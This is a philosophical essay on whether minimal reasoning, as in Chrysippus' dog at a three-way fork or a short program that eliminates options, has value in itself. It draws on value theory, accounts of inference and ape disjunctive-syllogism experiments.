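# Whether Minimal Reasoning Has Value in Itself, in Animals and in Simple Programs

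## The question and the kinds of value it turns on

Many philosophers hold that reason is valuable in itself, not only for what it helps people get. Immanuel Kant, the most influential of them, held that every rational being has a dignity above all price. Nearly all of this tradition concerns human beings, who can put their reasons into words and reconsider them. But many animals and some very short computer programs also seem to reason a little. Minimal reasoning here means moving from some information to a conclusion or an action because of the content of that information, without language, reflection or any grasp of reasons as reasons. The question is whether such reasoning has value in itself or is only useful, as a hammer is.

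The standard example is a story about a hunting dog told by the Stoic logician Chrysippus (280–204 BC). His own text is lost, but the sceptic Sextus Empiricus retold the story about four centuries later, and Aberdein quotes the passage in *Logic for Dogs*. The dog comes to a place where three paths meet, sniffs at two of them, finds that the quarry took neither, and rushes down the third without sniffing. According to Chrysippus, the dog "in effect reasons": the animal went this way, or that way, or the other; it did not go this way; it did not go that way; so it went the other. Logicians now call this pattern disjunctive syllogism, and Chrysippus listed it among his "indemonstrables", the forms of argument so obviously correct that no proof of them is possible or necessary. With three paths, the dog has to apply it twice, first going from "A or B or C" and "not A" to "B or C", and then from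 "B or C" and "not B" to "C".

A few lines of code can do the same. The program stores a list of three letters, deletes a letter whenever it receives "not" followed by that letter, and prints the last one left. Given "A or B or C, not A, not B", it prints C. Now suppose that the hare has escaped, so the dog gains nothing from the right turn, and that nobody reads the program's answer on the screen. Is there still anything good about what happened in either case?

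Whether Chrysippus' dog reasons has been disputed since antiquity. In 1615 scholars at Cambridge debated before King James whether dogs could make syllogisms. John Preston argued that they could, Matthew Wren replied that the dog had only followed its keen sense of smell, and the King sided with Preston. Philo of Alexandria had raised a deeper objection long before. As Floridi reconstructs it in *Scepticism, Animal Rationality and the Fortune of Chrysippus' Dog*, only the observer interprets the dog's behaviour in terms of beliefs and inferences, and if the dog were using a syllogism, so would everyone who looks for a lost object. Floridi also doubts that Chrysippus meant the story literally, since the Stoics denied reason to animals. What reasoning requires is a question for later. Even if the dog and a program both reason, it remains open whether their reasoning is valuable in itself, partly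 because "valuable in itself" can mean several things.

### Four kinds of value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking, and want to know what is good about pleasure, at some point the answer has to be "it just is". The goodness of whatever we have reached by then explains the goodness of everything before it.

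Philosophers used to call that goodness "intrinsic" and contrast it with "instrumental". Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argued that this pairing conflates two distinctions. The first is between final value, which something has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. The second is between intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties, and extrinsic value, which depends on its relations to other things. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. Its value would then be both final and extrinsic. Others give the example of a pen that is precious for its history. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) concludes that some final values are not intrinsic. Many authors still write "intrinsic value"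 when they mean final value, and the Stanford entry does so deliberately, out of respect for tradition.

The distinction matters for the dog because the validity of its inference depends only on the inference, while the truth of its conclusion depends on where the hare went. Someone who thinks reasoning is good because it puts a creature in touch with reality is claiming that reasoning has a final but partly extrinsic value, and the concept of final value allows this.

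Korsgaard treated the distinction between ends and means as one about how people value things. Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, objects that things can also be useful without anyone's valuing them. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers. And a miser values money for its own sake, although it has only instrumental value. So neither a programmer's fondness for her first working program nor the fact that no one reads its output is evidence about whether the program has final value.

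Fundamental value, the kind most at issue here, is value that does not derive from the value of anything else. Regan (2003), in *How to Be a Moorean*, gives a short regress argument that instrumental value cannot be of this kind. If a thing is valuable because of its consequences, the consequences must be valuable. If they too are valuable only for their consequences, the same is true of those, and eventually something must be valuable on other grounds. Regan thinks "instrumental value" is little more than a courtesy title. He argues in the same way about constitutive value, the value something has as part of a valuable whole, and adds an example. Take a whole worth W, made of two identical parts, neither worth anything alone. By symmetry, each part's share should be W/2. But anyone who loses one part loses all of W, so the reason for saving a part has strength W, and it would be a mistake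 to let the part go in order to create something worth ¾W, even though ¾W is more than the part's share. If we instead measure each part by the full loss, the two parts add up to 2W, twice the value of the whole. Regan concludes that in such cases there is no non-arbitrary way to allocate the value. So we cannot find the fundamental value of one inference by dividing the evident worth of a thoughtful human life by the number of inferences in it.

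Fundamental value can rest on plain facts about a thing without deriving from the *value* of anything else. Pleasure, for example, may be good because of how it feels. Fundamental value can also depend on context. Regan's example is a Gutenberg Bible, which might be more valuable if it were the only one left, though its value would not derive from that of any other object.

### Moore's isolation test and very small cases

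The best-known method for judging whether something like the dog's inference has value of this kind comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). As Darwall explains in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, Moore separated the question of which actions we ought to perform from the question of which things "ought to exist for their own sakes". To answer the second, he proposed imagining the thing in absolute isolation, with nothing else in the universe, and judging whether its existence would be good. This rules out usefulness, because there is nothing left for the thing to be useful to. Moore used the method against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. A hedonist has to say that a world of pure pleasure, without knowledge, love or beauty, is better than a world with all of these and slightly less pleasure, and Moore found this absurd.

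Most people would probably feel little about a universe that contained only a program printing C. I do not think this counts heavily against the program, because imagining things in isolation suits large differences in value, and this one would be tiny. People who can rank a loveless world below a loving one may be unable to tell zero value from slightly more than zero. Isolation also removes the paths and the hare that "it went down the third path" is about, and without them it is doubtful that the remaining event is an inference at all.

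Regan's point about context makes matters worse. If fundamental value can vary with surroundings, the isolated case is simply the wrong case to look at, and one has to judge the thing in a specified context instead. Moore himself supplied a further reason for caution with his principle of organic unities, according to which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought very valuable, although the consciousness and the object each have little value alone. An inference might likewise be worth nothing by itself and make a great difference inside a life. (That would be constitutive value, though, and so not what a defender of minimal reasoning is after.)

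Roderick Chisholm later changed the test in a way that helps a little. He asks what attitude would be fitting toward a state considered as such, without reference to its circumstances or consequences, so we no longer have to imagine an otherwise empty universe. The dog's reasoning does better on this version, since it seems quite natural to feel slight approval of a neat inference. But it is hard to know whether we approve of this event or of the argument form, which would be just as neat if no dog had ever used it.

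### Basic intrinsic value

If reasoning has some value of its own, there is a problem about which piece of reasoning has it. Gilbert Harman noticed in 1967 that adding up the value of a whole's parts can count the same value more than once. In the Stanford entry's example, a whole contains three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, so it should be worth 60. But the pairs of goods are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, and including them brings the total to 180. The remedy is to count only *basic* intrinsic value, which a state has without deriving it from the value of its parts. Michael Zimmerman suggests, roughly, that a state has basic value when none of its proper parts has any intrinsic value. Fred Feldman adds that basic value must come in a determinate amount and that no organic unity can defeat it.

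If each elimination is good on its own, the dog's inference at the fork contains two goods, and a dog that eliminates nine paths out of ten does something four and a half times as valuable. If an elimination is good only as a step towards an answer, the basic unit of value is the completed inference, and the number of paths makes no difference. In the program, each elimination is itself a string of machine operations, which can be divided until the pieces are no longer reasoning by anyone's standard. So the basic unit can be no smaller than the smallest thing that counts as reasoning, whatever that turns out to be.

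Anyone who accepts Feldman's conditions and holds that minimal reasoning has value in itself must assign it some definite amount of value, however small, and hold that it keeps this value even when it serves a swindler. Anyone who thinks reasoning is good only when it serves good ends must look for the basic value elsewhere, perhaps in the combination of the reasoning and the end.

### The act, the capacity and the being

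"Reasoning is valuable" may be a claim about an act, a capacity or a being. An act of reasoning is a particular event, such as a dog working out one morning which way a hare went. The dog keeps its capacity to reason while it is asleep, and a program, if it has the capacity at all, keeps it while stored unused on a disk. The being is the dog itself, or whatever corresponds to the dog in the program's case, which could be the file, the running process or the computer.

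Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, argues that philosophers who appear to disagree about such bearers are often talking past each other. Those he calls Mooreans ascribe value to states of affairs, such as someone's being pleased, and hold that we should bring about as much of it as we can. Those he calls Kantians ascribe value to beings, and hold that such beings deserve respect and consideration. Bradley thinks these are two different concepts of value, and that neither value derives from the other. To argue for this, he compares states of affairs in which a woman named Jane is mildly happy for ten seconds, extremely happy for ten years, or extremely unhappy for ten years. Jane figures equally in all three, so her own value cannot explain why one is so much better than another. Likewise, the dog figures equally in its blunders and its sound inferences, so its own value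 cannot explain why the sound inferences would be better.

Capacities are hard to place in this scheme. Noah Lemos describes a world full of permanently unconscious people and judges that there would be nothing intrinsically good about it. Bradley replies that Kantians can agree, since such people may still be owed respect even if their existence does not make the world better. Programs that nobody ever runs perform no acts of reasoning, so a Moorean who values only those acts would find no intrinsic value in them. A Kantian would have to decide whether a capacity that is never exercised makes its owner the kind of being that is owed respect, and the answer is not obvious.

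The difference between acts and beings has large practical consequences because only beings have moral standing. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an entity as having moral standing if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Utilitarians take this to mean that we must count the entity's welfare when calculating what is best. Others take it to mean that there are reasons to act for the entity's sake, and that ignoring them wrongs the entity. Many authors allow degrees of standing. Value in an act of reasoning does not establish that the reasoner has standing in either sense. An inference is not in itself a benefit to anyone, and a reason to want more inferences in the world need not be a reason to do anything for the sake of whatever makes them.

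Suppose someone deletes our program halfway through its list and immediately starts a different program, which completes the same inference. Nothing of value is missing if all the value lies in completed acts, but if the first program had standing, it had a claim that the second program's success does not meet. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) draws a closely related distinction between things with final value on whose behalf we have reasons and those that only add value to something larger. The Stanford entry on moral status warns against inferring standing from the badness of an act. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it might lead people to mistreat one another, which is a reason to spare the animal, but not for the animal's sake.

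Conversely, the value of reasoning may depend on the standing of the reasoner. Bradley finds it plausible that Jane's happiness would have no value if Jane herself did not matter. If reasoning is like happiness in this respect, the dog's inference can be good only if the dog already has standing, and one would have to establish that first. I am not sure that it is. Happiness is good for someone, whereas the value of an inference, if it has any, might be more like the value of a beautiful object.

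### The argument and where it can fail

The argument for the value of minimal reasoning is short:

1. Reasoning has fundamental value.
2. This system (the dog, or the program) reasons.
3. So something of fundamental value is present.

The conclusion is modest, since it leaves open how much value there is and does not imply that the system has moral standing. Even so, the argument for it can be disputed at several points.

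One can deny that anything has value of the kind claimed. Peter Geach argued that nothing is simply good, only good *as* something. A yellow bird is a yellow animal, but a good singer need not be a good person. Likewise, the program's inference may be a good inference without being a good event. Zimmerman has replied that Geach's tests do not show what Geach thought, and that Moore's "good" was in any case a specifically moral kind of goodness. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, argues instead that all judgments of goodness rest on the concept of being good *for* someone. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether the program's inference is good without saying whom it is good for. For the dog's inference, the dog is at least a plausible answer. Regan thinks "good for" does not avoid the puzzles about "good", since the hard part of both is the idea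 that something is to be aimed at.

One can also accept that some things have fundamental value and deny that reasoning is one of them. A hedonist will say that reasoning is valuable only for getting pleasure and avoiding pain. Hedonism is a minority view, but one can reject it and still deny that reasoning has fundamental value. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, one of the longest on record, includes knowledge, understanding and wisdom, but not reasoning as such.

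A subtler worry is that "reasoning" changes meaning between the two premises. Regan imagines Alice, who rescues a stranger from a burning building. A trained rescue dog might have done the same. But Alice, if she acts as a moral agent, sees the stranger's life as something to be preserved, and she can ask whether her own desires are worth acting on, which Regan thinks the dog cannot do. If reason is precious because of this ability to step back and judge, then the reasoning that has fundamental value is not the kind that the dog and the program do, and the conclusion does not follow. A defender of the argument has to find something valuable that Alice's thinking shares with the dog's.

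Finally, one can deny that the system reasons. Philo denied that the dog does, arguing that the observer supplied the syllogism. This objection is easier to make against the program, since it would delete the same letters whether they stood for paths, murder suspects or nothing. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how little a process can involve and still count as reasoning.

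## What the simplest reasoning consists of

Standards for what counts as reasoning range from behaving in a useful way to judging that one's premises support one's conclusion. They can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest, and Chrysippus' dog can be tested against each in turn. The ranking is partly a convenience. *Rethinking Inference*, a paper on humans and other animals, instead sorts transfers of information along three separate dimensions, and a creature can be advanced in one respect and backward in another. Still, the ranking helps show what each stronger standard adds, and so how much a defender of the value of minimal reasoning has to find in the dog.

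### Adaptive and consistent behaviour

The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished several senses of "rational behaviour", two of which concern only what the behaviour achieves. Behaviour is *economically* rational if it maximises some expected utility. Economists test for this by checking whether choices are consistent, since someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple cannot be maximising any utility. Behaviour is *biologically* rational if it promotes survival and reproduction. Starlings meet both standards when they walk to food that is very close and fly to food farther away, because this gives them the greatest net gain of energy.

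Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, think the economic and biological standards are too easily met to settle whether animals are rational in the sense philosophers care about. A digestive system can be economically rational, and so can an addict who takes as much of the drug as possible. The biological standard excludes the addict but includes plants. Melis and Monsó make the same complaint about Daniel Dennett's proposal that a system has intentions whenever describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is useful, since a thermostat then "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer.

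Chrysippus' dog easily meets both standards, because taking the right path without stopping to sniff saves time, whatever went on inside the dog. A dog born with a reflex that sent it the right way would meet them too. The standards are therefore a poor basis for the argument about value. Anyone who holds that reasoning has fundamental value, and counts all economically rational behaviour as reasoning, must also say that digestion has fundamental value. *The questions of animal rationality* (2006) explores the possibility that animal behaviour is rational in some richer sense without coming from reasoning on the human model.

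### Behaviour explained by what a state represents

A natural addition is some role for the animal's own information. Melis and Monsó give the example of catching a ball. To explain why someone catches it, we have to mention where she thinks the ball is and that she wants to catch it. But physiology is enough to explain each small adjustment of her muscles, and these would be much the same if she were only pretending.

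In *Minimal rationality*, Dretske (2006) holds that behavior is rational in the lowest sense when thought controls it. A blink is biologically rational because it protects the eye, but it isn't minimally rational because no thought controls it. The reasons for the behavior need not be good. A man who drinks poison because he thinks it is water is minimally rational, even though drinking it is very bad for his fitness.

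A thought controls behaviour only if *what* it represents helps explain that behaviour. In Dretske's example, a soprano sings some words on a high note and shatters a glass, which would have shattered whatever the words meant. Lockery and Stich describe why the content of a belief might likewise fail to explain behaviour. Fred walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is one there. But he also walks because his muscles contract in response to impulses from his nervous system. If neuroscience can explain the whole movement, it is unclear what is left for the content of his belief to explain.

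Dretske's solution was to distinguish what triggers a movement from what explains why the trigger has that effect. Suppose a state of the dog's brain occurs when there is fresh scent and makes the dog run. Its electrical properties explain how it moves the muscles. But the state became connected to running because, earlier in the dog's life, it occurred when quarry was ahead, and running was then rewarded. So what the state indicates explains why it now makes the dog run. An inborn reflex has no such history in the individual's life, so Dretske thought that content does not explain it.

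A trained hunting dog very probably meets Dretske's condition. Reasoning requires something like this condition, because without it Philo would be right that the content exists only in the observer's description. But the condition is not sufficient for reasoning. A dog that has learned a single response to a single smell very probably meets it too, and following a fresh scent does not involve working anything out.

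### Inference without language

Inference adds a step from one content to another. As Melis (2026) explains in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, psychologists who study animals often follow David Premack's contrast between association, which connects two events that the animal has perceived, and inference, which connects a perceived event with an imagined one. If a dog tracking a hare finds no scent on two of three paths and infers that the hare took the third, it connects what it has perceived with an event it has not perceived.

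Chrysippus described this step with "or" and "not", and it is hard to see what could play the part of these words in an animal without language. José Luis Bermúdez's answer is a "proto-logic" that does without them. In place of negation it has pairs of contrary properties, such as present and absent. A speaker can put "it is not the case that" in front of any sentence at all. The dog only has to represent the hare as *absent from* a path, and absence is a feature that a place can have, much like being wet. In place of the conditional, the animal has an expectation, drawn from causal regularities it has met, that one situation goes with another. Since "A or B" is equivalent to "if not A, then B", the dog can also manage without "or":

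1. If the hare is absent from the first two paths, it is present on the third.
2. The hare is absent from the first two paths.
3. So the hare is present on the third.

This inference doesn't require the dog to think about its own thoughts, which Bermúdez believes is possible only with language. The weak point is the first line. If the dog learned it from many forks where the first two paths were blank and the third was not, proto-logic is close to habit. If the dog instead works it out from the fact that the hare must be somewhere, the dog is using "or" after all, and we need to explain how it represents "or".

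Michael Rescorla avoids this problem by proposing that the dog reasons with something like a map rather than anything like a sentence. The dog assigns a probability to each possible location of the hare and updates these probabilities as it sniffs, using Bayes' theorem. Suppose each of the three paths starts at 1/3, and the dog detects a trail nine times out of ten when there is one and never when there isn't. Each time the dog sniffs a path and smells nothing, that path's weight is multiplied by 0.1. After the dog has found nothing on two paths, the three have relative weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, so the probability that the hare took the third is 1/1.2, or about 83%. If the dog never missed a trail, the probability would be 100%, as in the syllogism. If it missed half of all trails, the probability would be only 50%, and it would benefit from sniffing again.

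Melis thinks the likeness to human reasoning is significant even if the animal uses no logical connectives. Its representations can still be accurate or inaccurate, it accepts the premises because of what it perceives, and it accepts the conclusion because of the premises. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) are stricter in *Inferential Transitions*. They hold that the core of inference is transitions between discursive representations, whose parts combine roughly as words do, and that rules built into the mind guide these transitions. A dog that only shifted probabilities around a mental map would not be inferring in this sense. But it would still reach a conclusion because of what its information is about, and it is hard to see why the format of its representations should affect the value of doing so.

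### Reasons tied to one context

Someone who has mastered disjunctive syllogism can apply it to paths, murder suspects or days of the week, but the dog may be able to apply it only to quarry. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that such a creature can still act for its own reasons. It occupies "islands of practical rationality" but lacks the general conceptual abilities that would let it take its information apart and recombine it for any purpose.

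On Hurley's account, an animal has reasons of its own only if it can combine its ends flexibly with what it perceives and can make mistakes. Salivating in the place where food usually arrives is not flexible enough. An animal will salivate there even if an experimenter removes the food whenever it does so (an omission schedule), so it cannot be salivating in order to get food. Such responses are not completely rigid, though. Rats approach a feeding place less once they are full or associate the food with nausea. They adjust to a change in how much the food is worth to them, but not to a change in which actions produce it. An agent in Hurley's sense adjusts to both, and can try another means when one fails.

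The dog meets this condition if it would lose interest in the third path after a large meal and would look for a way round a fallen tree that blocked the path. If it still wanted to catch the hare but ran down a path where it had just found no trace of it, it would be making a mistake by the standard of its own ends, not only the huntsman's. Hurley does not require the dog to be conscious of its reason, or the workings of its brain to resemble the reasoning. She accepts that those workings may be an unreadable "bowl of spaghetti".

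A creature could meet Hurley's condition without ever excluding an alternative, so the condition is not strictly stronger than Bermúdez's. It adds the requirement that the reason belong to the creature itself. Part of the dog's visual system might pass from one representation to another without the *dog* inferring anything. The inference is more plausibly the dog's own if the dog can use the result to pursue its various ends. This matters to anyone who thinks the value of reasoning depends on the reasoner.

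### Evidence that defeats a belief

Reasoners also change their minds. In an example from Melis and Monsó, a thirsty gazelle scans a waterhole, detects no predators and comes to believe that it is safe to drink there. Then it hears a rustle in the bushes, comes to believe the opposite, and runs away. The rustle *overrides* the earlier evidence because it supports the opposite conclusion. Melis and Monsó call this response unreflective because the gazelle only has to be sensitive to its evidence, not examine it, and they think many animals can respond this way. The dog does so if, halfway down the third path, it sees the hare on the first and turns round.

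Other evidence *undermines* a belief by removing the support for it without supporting the opposite conclusion. Suppose the dog finds no scent on the first two paths, then notices that a stream has flooded the first. It has no new reason to think the hare went that way, but it can no longer rule out that path from the lack of scent. A dog that understood this would hesitate or look for another clue. Melis and Monsó regard the ability to respond to such evidence as a key demonstration that an animal can reflect on its reasons, and they argue that some species probably have this ability.

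This test is less decisive than it looks, because Rescorla's kind of dog could hesitate without ever considering its evidence *as* evidence. If wet ground automatically reduces how much the absence of a scent counts, the first path returns to its full weight and the probability of the third falls from about 83% to about 48%, so the dog hesitates. Sensitivity to undermining evidence certainly makes a better reasoner, but it may not require reflection.

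### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, set a more demanding condition, which philosophers call the taking condition. To infer, a thinker has to take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion *because* of that.

A case that Melis adapts from Errol Lord helps show why one might want such a condition. Sam believes that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams played each other that day, so the premise is an excellent reason for the conclusion. But Sam detests Real Madrid and would have reached the same conclusion from almost any belief. His premise came before his conclusion and supports it, but the connection between them in his mind is accidental. A second reason for the condition is that drawing a conclusion feels like something we do, and people hold us responsible for it, which would be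 odd if conclusions simply happened to us.

The difficulty goes back to Lewis Carroll, who published a short dialogue about it in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means *believing* that they support it, this belief is a further premise. If the dog needs that premise to get from "A, B or C", "not A" and "not B" to "C", it will also need to believe that all four premises together support "C", then that all five do, and so on without end, so it will never reach "C". Replacing the belief with an intuition does not obviously help. Eric Marcus has pointed out that if accepting a supposed fact is meant to justify the inference, that acceptance will itself need to be justified.

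At some point a thinker has to move from premises to conclusion without first accepting that the move is a good one. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* therefore argues for dropping the "taking condition", which requires that acceptance. On its account, inference requires only that the thinker's representations cause one another in the right way and belong to her, not merely to some subsystem of her brain. This can happen in a tennis player who has no time to think through premises in the middle of a game. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum keep a form of taking but think that following a built-in rule is enough for it. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes a feeling that the conclusion follows, which is more than a bare causal process but less than a belief about one's own beliefs.

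Melis builds on this proposal to formulate an unreflective version of the taking condition. The thinker's dispositions must serve an accurate and coherent picture of the world, so that she would normally give up the conclusion if she came to doubt a premise. A feeling of being right or unsure must also accompany the step and help her go ahead or hold back. Such feelings are fallible. In a study by Valerie Thompson and colleagues that Melis discusses, people's feelings followed the plausibility of a conclusion more closely than its validity.

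The dog could satisfy Melis's version if it rushed down the third path because the step felt right, but there is no reason to think it satisfies any version that requires a judgement about premises. If taking consists partly in a feeling, however, a system without feelings cannot take its premises to support anything. Melis relaxed the condition to include animals, but the relaxed version might exclude programs altogether.

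### Buckner's lower bound

In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds*, Buckner (2019) tries to establish how little rational inference can involve. He opposes the view, which he calls classical inferentialism, that creatures without language cannot make rational inferences. In his model, a practical inference is essentially a judgement that a situation belongs to a certain kind. The animal compares its situation with kinds it has learned and acts on the best match. People often judge in a similar way. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of a woman called Linda. Because the description resembled their idea of a feminist, they judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

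Buckner argues that judging by resemblance can also be rational in two respects. It explains the action as done for reasons, because the comparison depends on how the agent represents the situation. It can also justify the action, if the agent compares features that matter in its environment. He adds that agents can sense how good a match is and hold back when it is poor, which gives them some control over judgements whose basis they cannot inspect.

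By this account, the simplest reasoning is simpler than reasoning by exclusion. A dog that recognises the fork as another case of "quarry ahead" could be rational without having eliminated anything. It is harder to see how resemblance could account for elimination itself, because the right path at one fork may look and smell like the wrong path at another. The right paths need have nothing in common except that the dog has ruled out the rest.

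### The case for a high floor

Many philosophers would say that a search for the lowest form of reasoning starts in the wrong place. On the *transformative* view of reason, which Matthew Boyle defends and McLear (2022) examines in *Rationality*, reason changes all the powers that people share with other animals, rather than adding one more. A woman and an ape may both see a fruit and want it, but "see" and "want" do not mean quite the same thing in the two cases. Johann Gottfried Herder wrote in 1772 that humans stand above animals in kind and not by "levels of more or less", and Hegel thought that thinking permeates even human feeling. The rival *additive* view holds that people have the same kind of perception and desire as other animals, plus a separate ability to monitor and regulate them.

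The case for the transformative view is serious. We can ask people why they believe something and criticise them if their grounds are bad, which would be pointless with a creature that could not consider whether its grounds were good. Donald Davidson argued that having a belief requires understanding that beliefs can be false, and so requires the concept of belief. The additive view also has trouble explaining how human thought is unified. If perceptions are in themselves no more reasons than headaches are, it is not clear how adding a capacity to inspect them could turn them into reasons. And if reason transforms all our mental capacities, the dog that rules out two paths and a detective who rules out two suspects do things that share a pattern and a name but not a common capacity. Whatever makes the detective's reasoning valuable would then be no ground for valuing the dog's.

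Hurley replies that this overintellectualises the mind. Having a reason can mean that something makes an action appropriate from the creature's own perspective, or that the creature can draw general inferences from concepts. Hurley thinks the case for a high minimum standard for reasoning slides from the first meaning to the second, more demanding one. Melis gives an example against Davidson. A chimpanzee guesses that food is in a certain cup and then sees that the cup is empty. It can correct itself by representing the food as not being there, without thinking that its previous representation was inaccurate. Carroll's regress is also a problem for a high standard, because human reasoning too has to proceed at some point without reflection. Every adult was once an infant, so those who believe in a difference of kind need to explain how one kind of mind grows into the other.

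Boyle's version of the transformative view implies that we cannot identify what kind of capacity human perception is without referring to reason. McLear defends a more moderate version, which he attributes to Kant. On this version, humans have the same capacities to perceive and desire as other animals, but reason affects when these capacities operate and with what content, for instance by controlling attention. If McLear is right, reason can change human thinking a great deal and still leave something that humans and other animals have in common.

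### Habit and search order

The level of reasoning the dog showed depends on what made it run, and explanations simpler than exclusion fit Chrysippus' story just as well. If Wren was right that the dog smelled the hare on the third path without slowing down, it did not choose that path by ruling out the other two.

The dog may instead have an inborn search order: sniff one path, sniff the next, and run down the third if both fail. This routine works well at forks with three paths, so it is biologically rational. But the dog need not represent any alternatives, and on Dretske's account the content of its states does not explain what it does, because it was born with the routine. At a fork with four paths, such a dog would still run down the third without sniffing, whereas a dog that reasoned by exclusion would sniff again because two paths remained.

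Alternatively, the dog may have learned over many hunts that running on after two blank sniffs leads to a hare. Such a habit is a rung above an inborn routine, since the blank sniffs now make the dog run because of what they have indicated in the past. But it is still one response to one cue. If the huntsman arranged for the hare to escape whenever the dog ran down the third path, a dog acting from habit would keep running down it, like the animal that keeps salivating even when salivating means it gets no food. How quickly the dog got it right also matters. Melis notes that psychologists treat gradual improvement as a mark of association and success on the first attempt as a mark of inference, and a dog at its first three-way fork has no habit for such forks.

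The contrast between habit and inference may be less sharp than these cases suggest. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language, where a transition's place depends on the kind of system, the representations it uses and the task. A dog that learned its habit at three-way forks and extended it correctly to forks with four or five paths would be some distance along this continuum, and at some point it would be unreasonable to keep calling its behavior a habit.

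### A working definition

For the argument about value, the floor should be high enough to exclude digestion and low enough not to settle the matter against dogs and programs in advance. A reasonable place for it is the following. A system reasons minimally if it has states that represent something, if it combines what they represent to reach a conclusion or action that none of them would have led to alone, and if it can go wrong in doing so, because the states may fail to support what it concludes or does. (This leaves out trivial inferences such as the one from "A and B" to "A", which is no great loss.)

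The definition includes Dretske's condition that content must explain behaviour. It also requires a step of the kind that Bermúdez and Rescorla describe, but the step can be in any format. It takes from Hurley the possibility of mistakes and the idea that a creature's reasoning may be limited to one kind of thing. It excludes Sam, because his conclusion did not depend on what his premise was about. It does not require flexible choice of means, sensitivity to undermining evidence, a feeling of rightness or a judgement that the premises support the conclusion. These make reasoning better or fuller, but a creature can work out where a hare went without them. The dog meets the definition if it rules out paths, but not if it follows an inborn search order. A dog with a learned habit is a borderline case, because it is unclear whether it uses two blank sniffs as two pieces of information or as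 a single signal.

Boghossian would reject this definition because it omits the taking condition, and Boyle because it treats human and animal reasoning as sharing a component. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not count updating a map as inference. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* would also require the representations to belong to the reasoner as a whole, which may mean that they have to be accessible to consciousness. Dennett, however, would find the definition too strict, because he thinks that once it is useful to describe a system as representing something, there is no further question about whether it really does.

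*Two kinds of purposive action* bears on the earlier worry that the dog's thinking lacks what makes Alice's precious. It distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. It attributes the apparent concern with rationality in the first kind entirely to nature. Minimal reasoning can be of the first kind. The dog may get things right because evolution and training have shaped it to, not because it cares about getting things right.

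## What experiments show about reasoning in animals

Psychologists can use cups and pieces of fruit to set up a choice like the one at Chrysippus' fork, and then add another option. Their main difficulty is that an animal can often choose correctly without inferring anything, so the value of an experiment depends mostly on its controls.

### Ruling out a cup

In the simplest test, which Josep Call gave to great apes in 2004, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups, shows the ape that one is empty and lets it choose. Many apes go straight to the other cup. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) lists other primates, songbirds and domestic dogs among the animals that have since passed. But an animal that merely avoids the empty cup will also pass, because only one other cup is left.

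Call later ruled out this explanation for apes by adding a third cup. He hid food in one of two cups behind a barrier while the third stood untouched in view. He then showed the apes one of the two hidden cups and let them choose between the other two. If the cup he showed was empty, the apes preferred the other hidden cup to the third cup, although they had not seen that either was empty. If the cup he showed had held the food, they had no preference, which was correct because both remaining cups were empty.

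The apes might still have treated each hidden cup as a separate "maybe" and ruled one out, without grasping that the other must then contain the food. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey designed a task for children that tests for this. The experimenter hides one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups, and one cup then turns out to be empty. Its partner must contain food, while each cup in the other pair has only a one-in-two chance, so the subject should stay with the first pair. If the first cup instead turns out to contain food, its partner must be empty, and the subject should switch to the other pair. A subject choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch two times in three.

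Jones and Call gave this task to 19 apes of four species at Twycross Zoo, and later to six chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. They compared the results with those of chimpanzees that Engelmann and colleagues had tested on Ngamba Island in Uganda.

| Group | Switched after an empty cup (ideal: 0%) | Switched after a cup with food (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ngamba chimpanzees | 52% | 85% |
| Twycross apes, experimenter removes the first cup | 60% | 69% |
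| Edinburgh chimpanzees | about 50% | about 25% |
| Random choice | 67% | 67% |

The first column is close to what Brian Leahy and Carey predict for a mind that cannot hold two possibilities open. Such a mind guesses one cup in each pair and treats both guesses as facts. If a guess proves wrong, it assumes the food is in the other cup of that pair. It then chooses between two supposed facts, so it switches half the time. Engelmann and colleagues concluded instead that chimpanzees reason with probabilities but have no concept of certainty. The Edinburgh result fits their theory badly, because those chimpanzees mostly stayed with a pair that had no food left.

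One young orangutan at Twycross did far better than the rest. When she picked the first cup herself, she switched after about 8% of empty cups and almost 90% of cups with food. But the rule "switch after a win, stay after a loss" would produce the same pattern. To test this, Jones and Call hid both pieces of food in the same pair on some trials, which reversed the correct response. The orangutan then made some errors that the rule predicts. On the ordinary trials in this mixed series, neither group of apes reliably distinguished empty cups from full ones. Jones and Call conclude that the four-cup task is beyond great apes, though they suspect that its many trials and small rewards encourage shortcuts.

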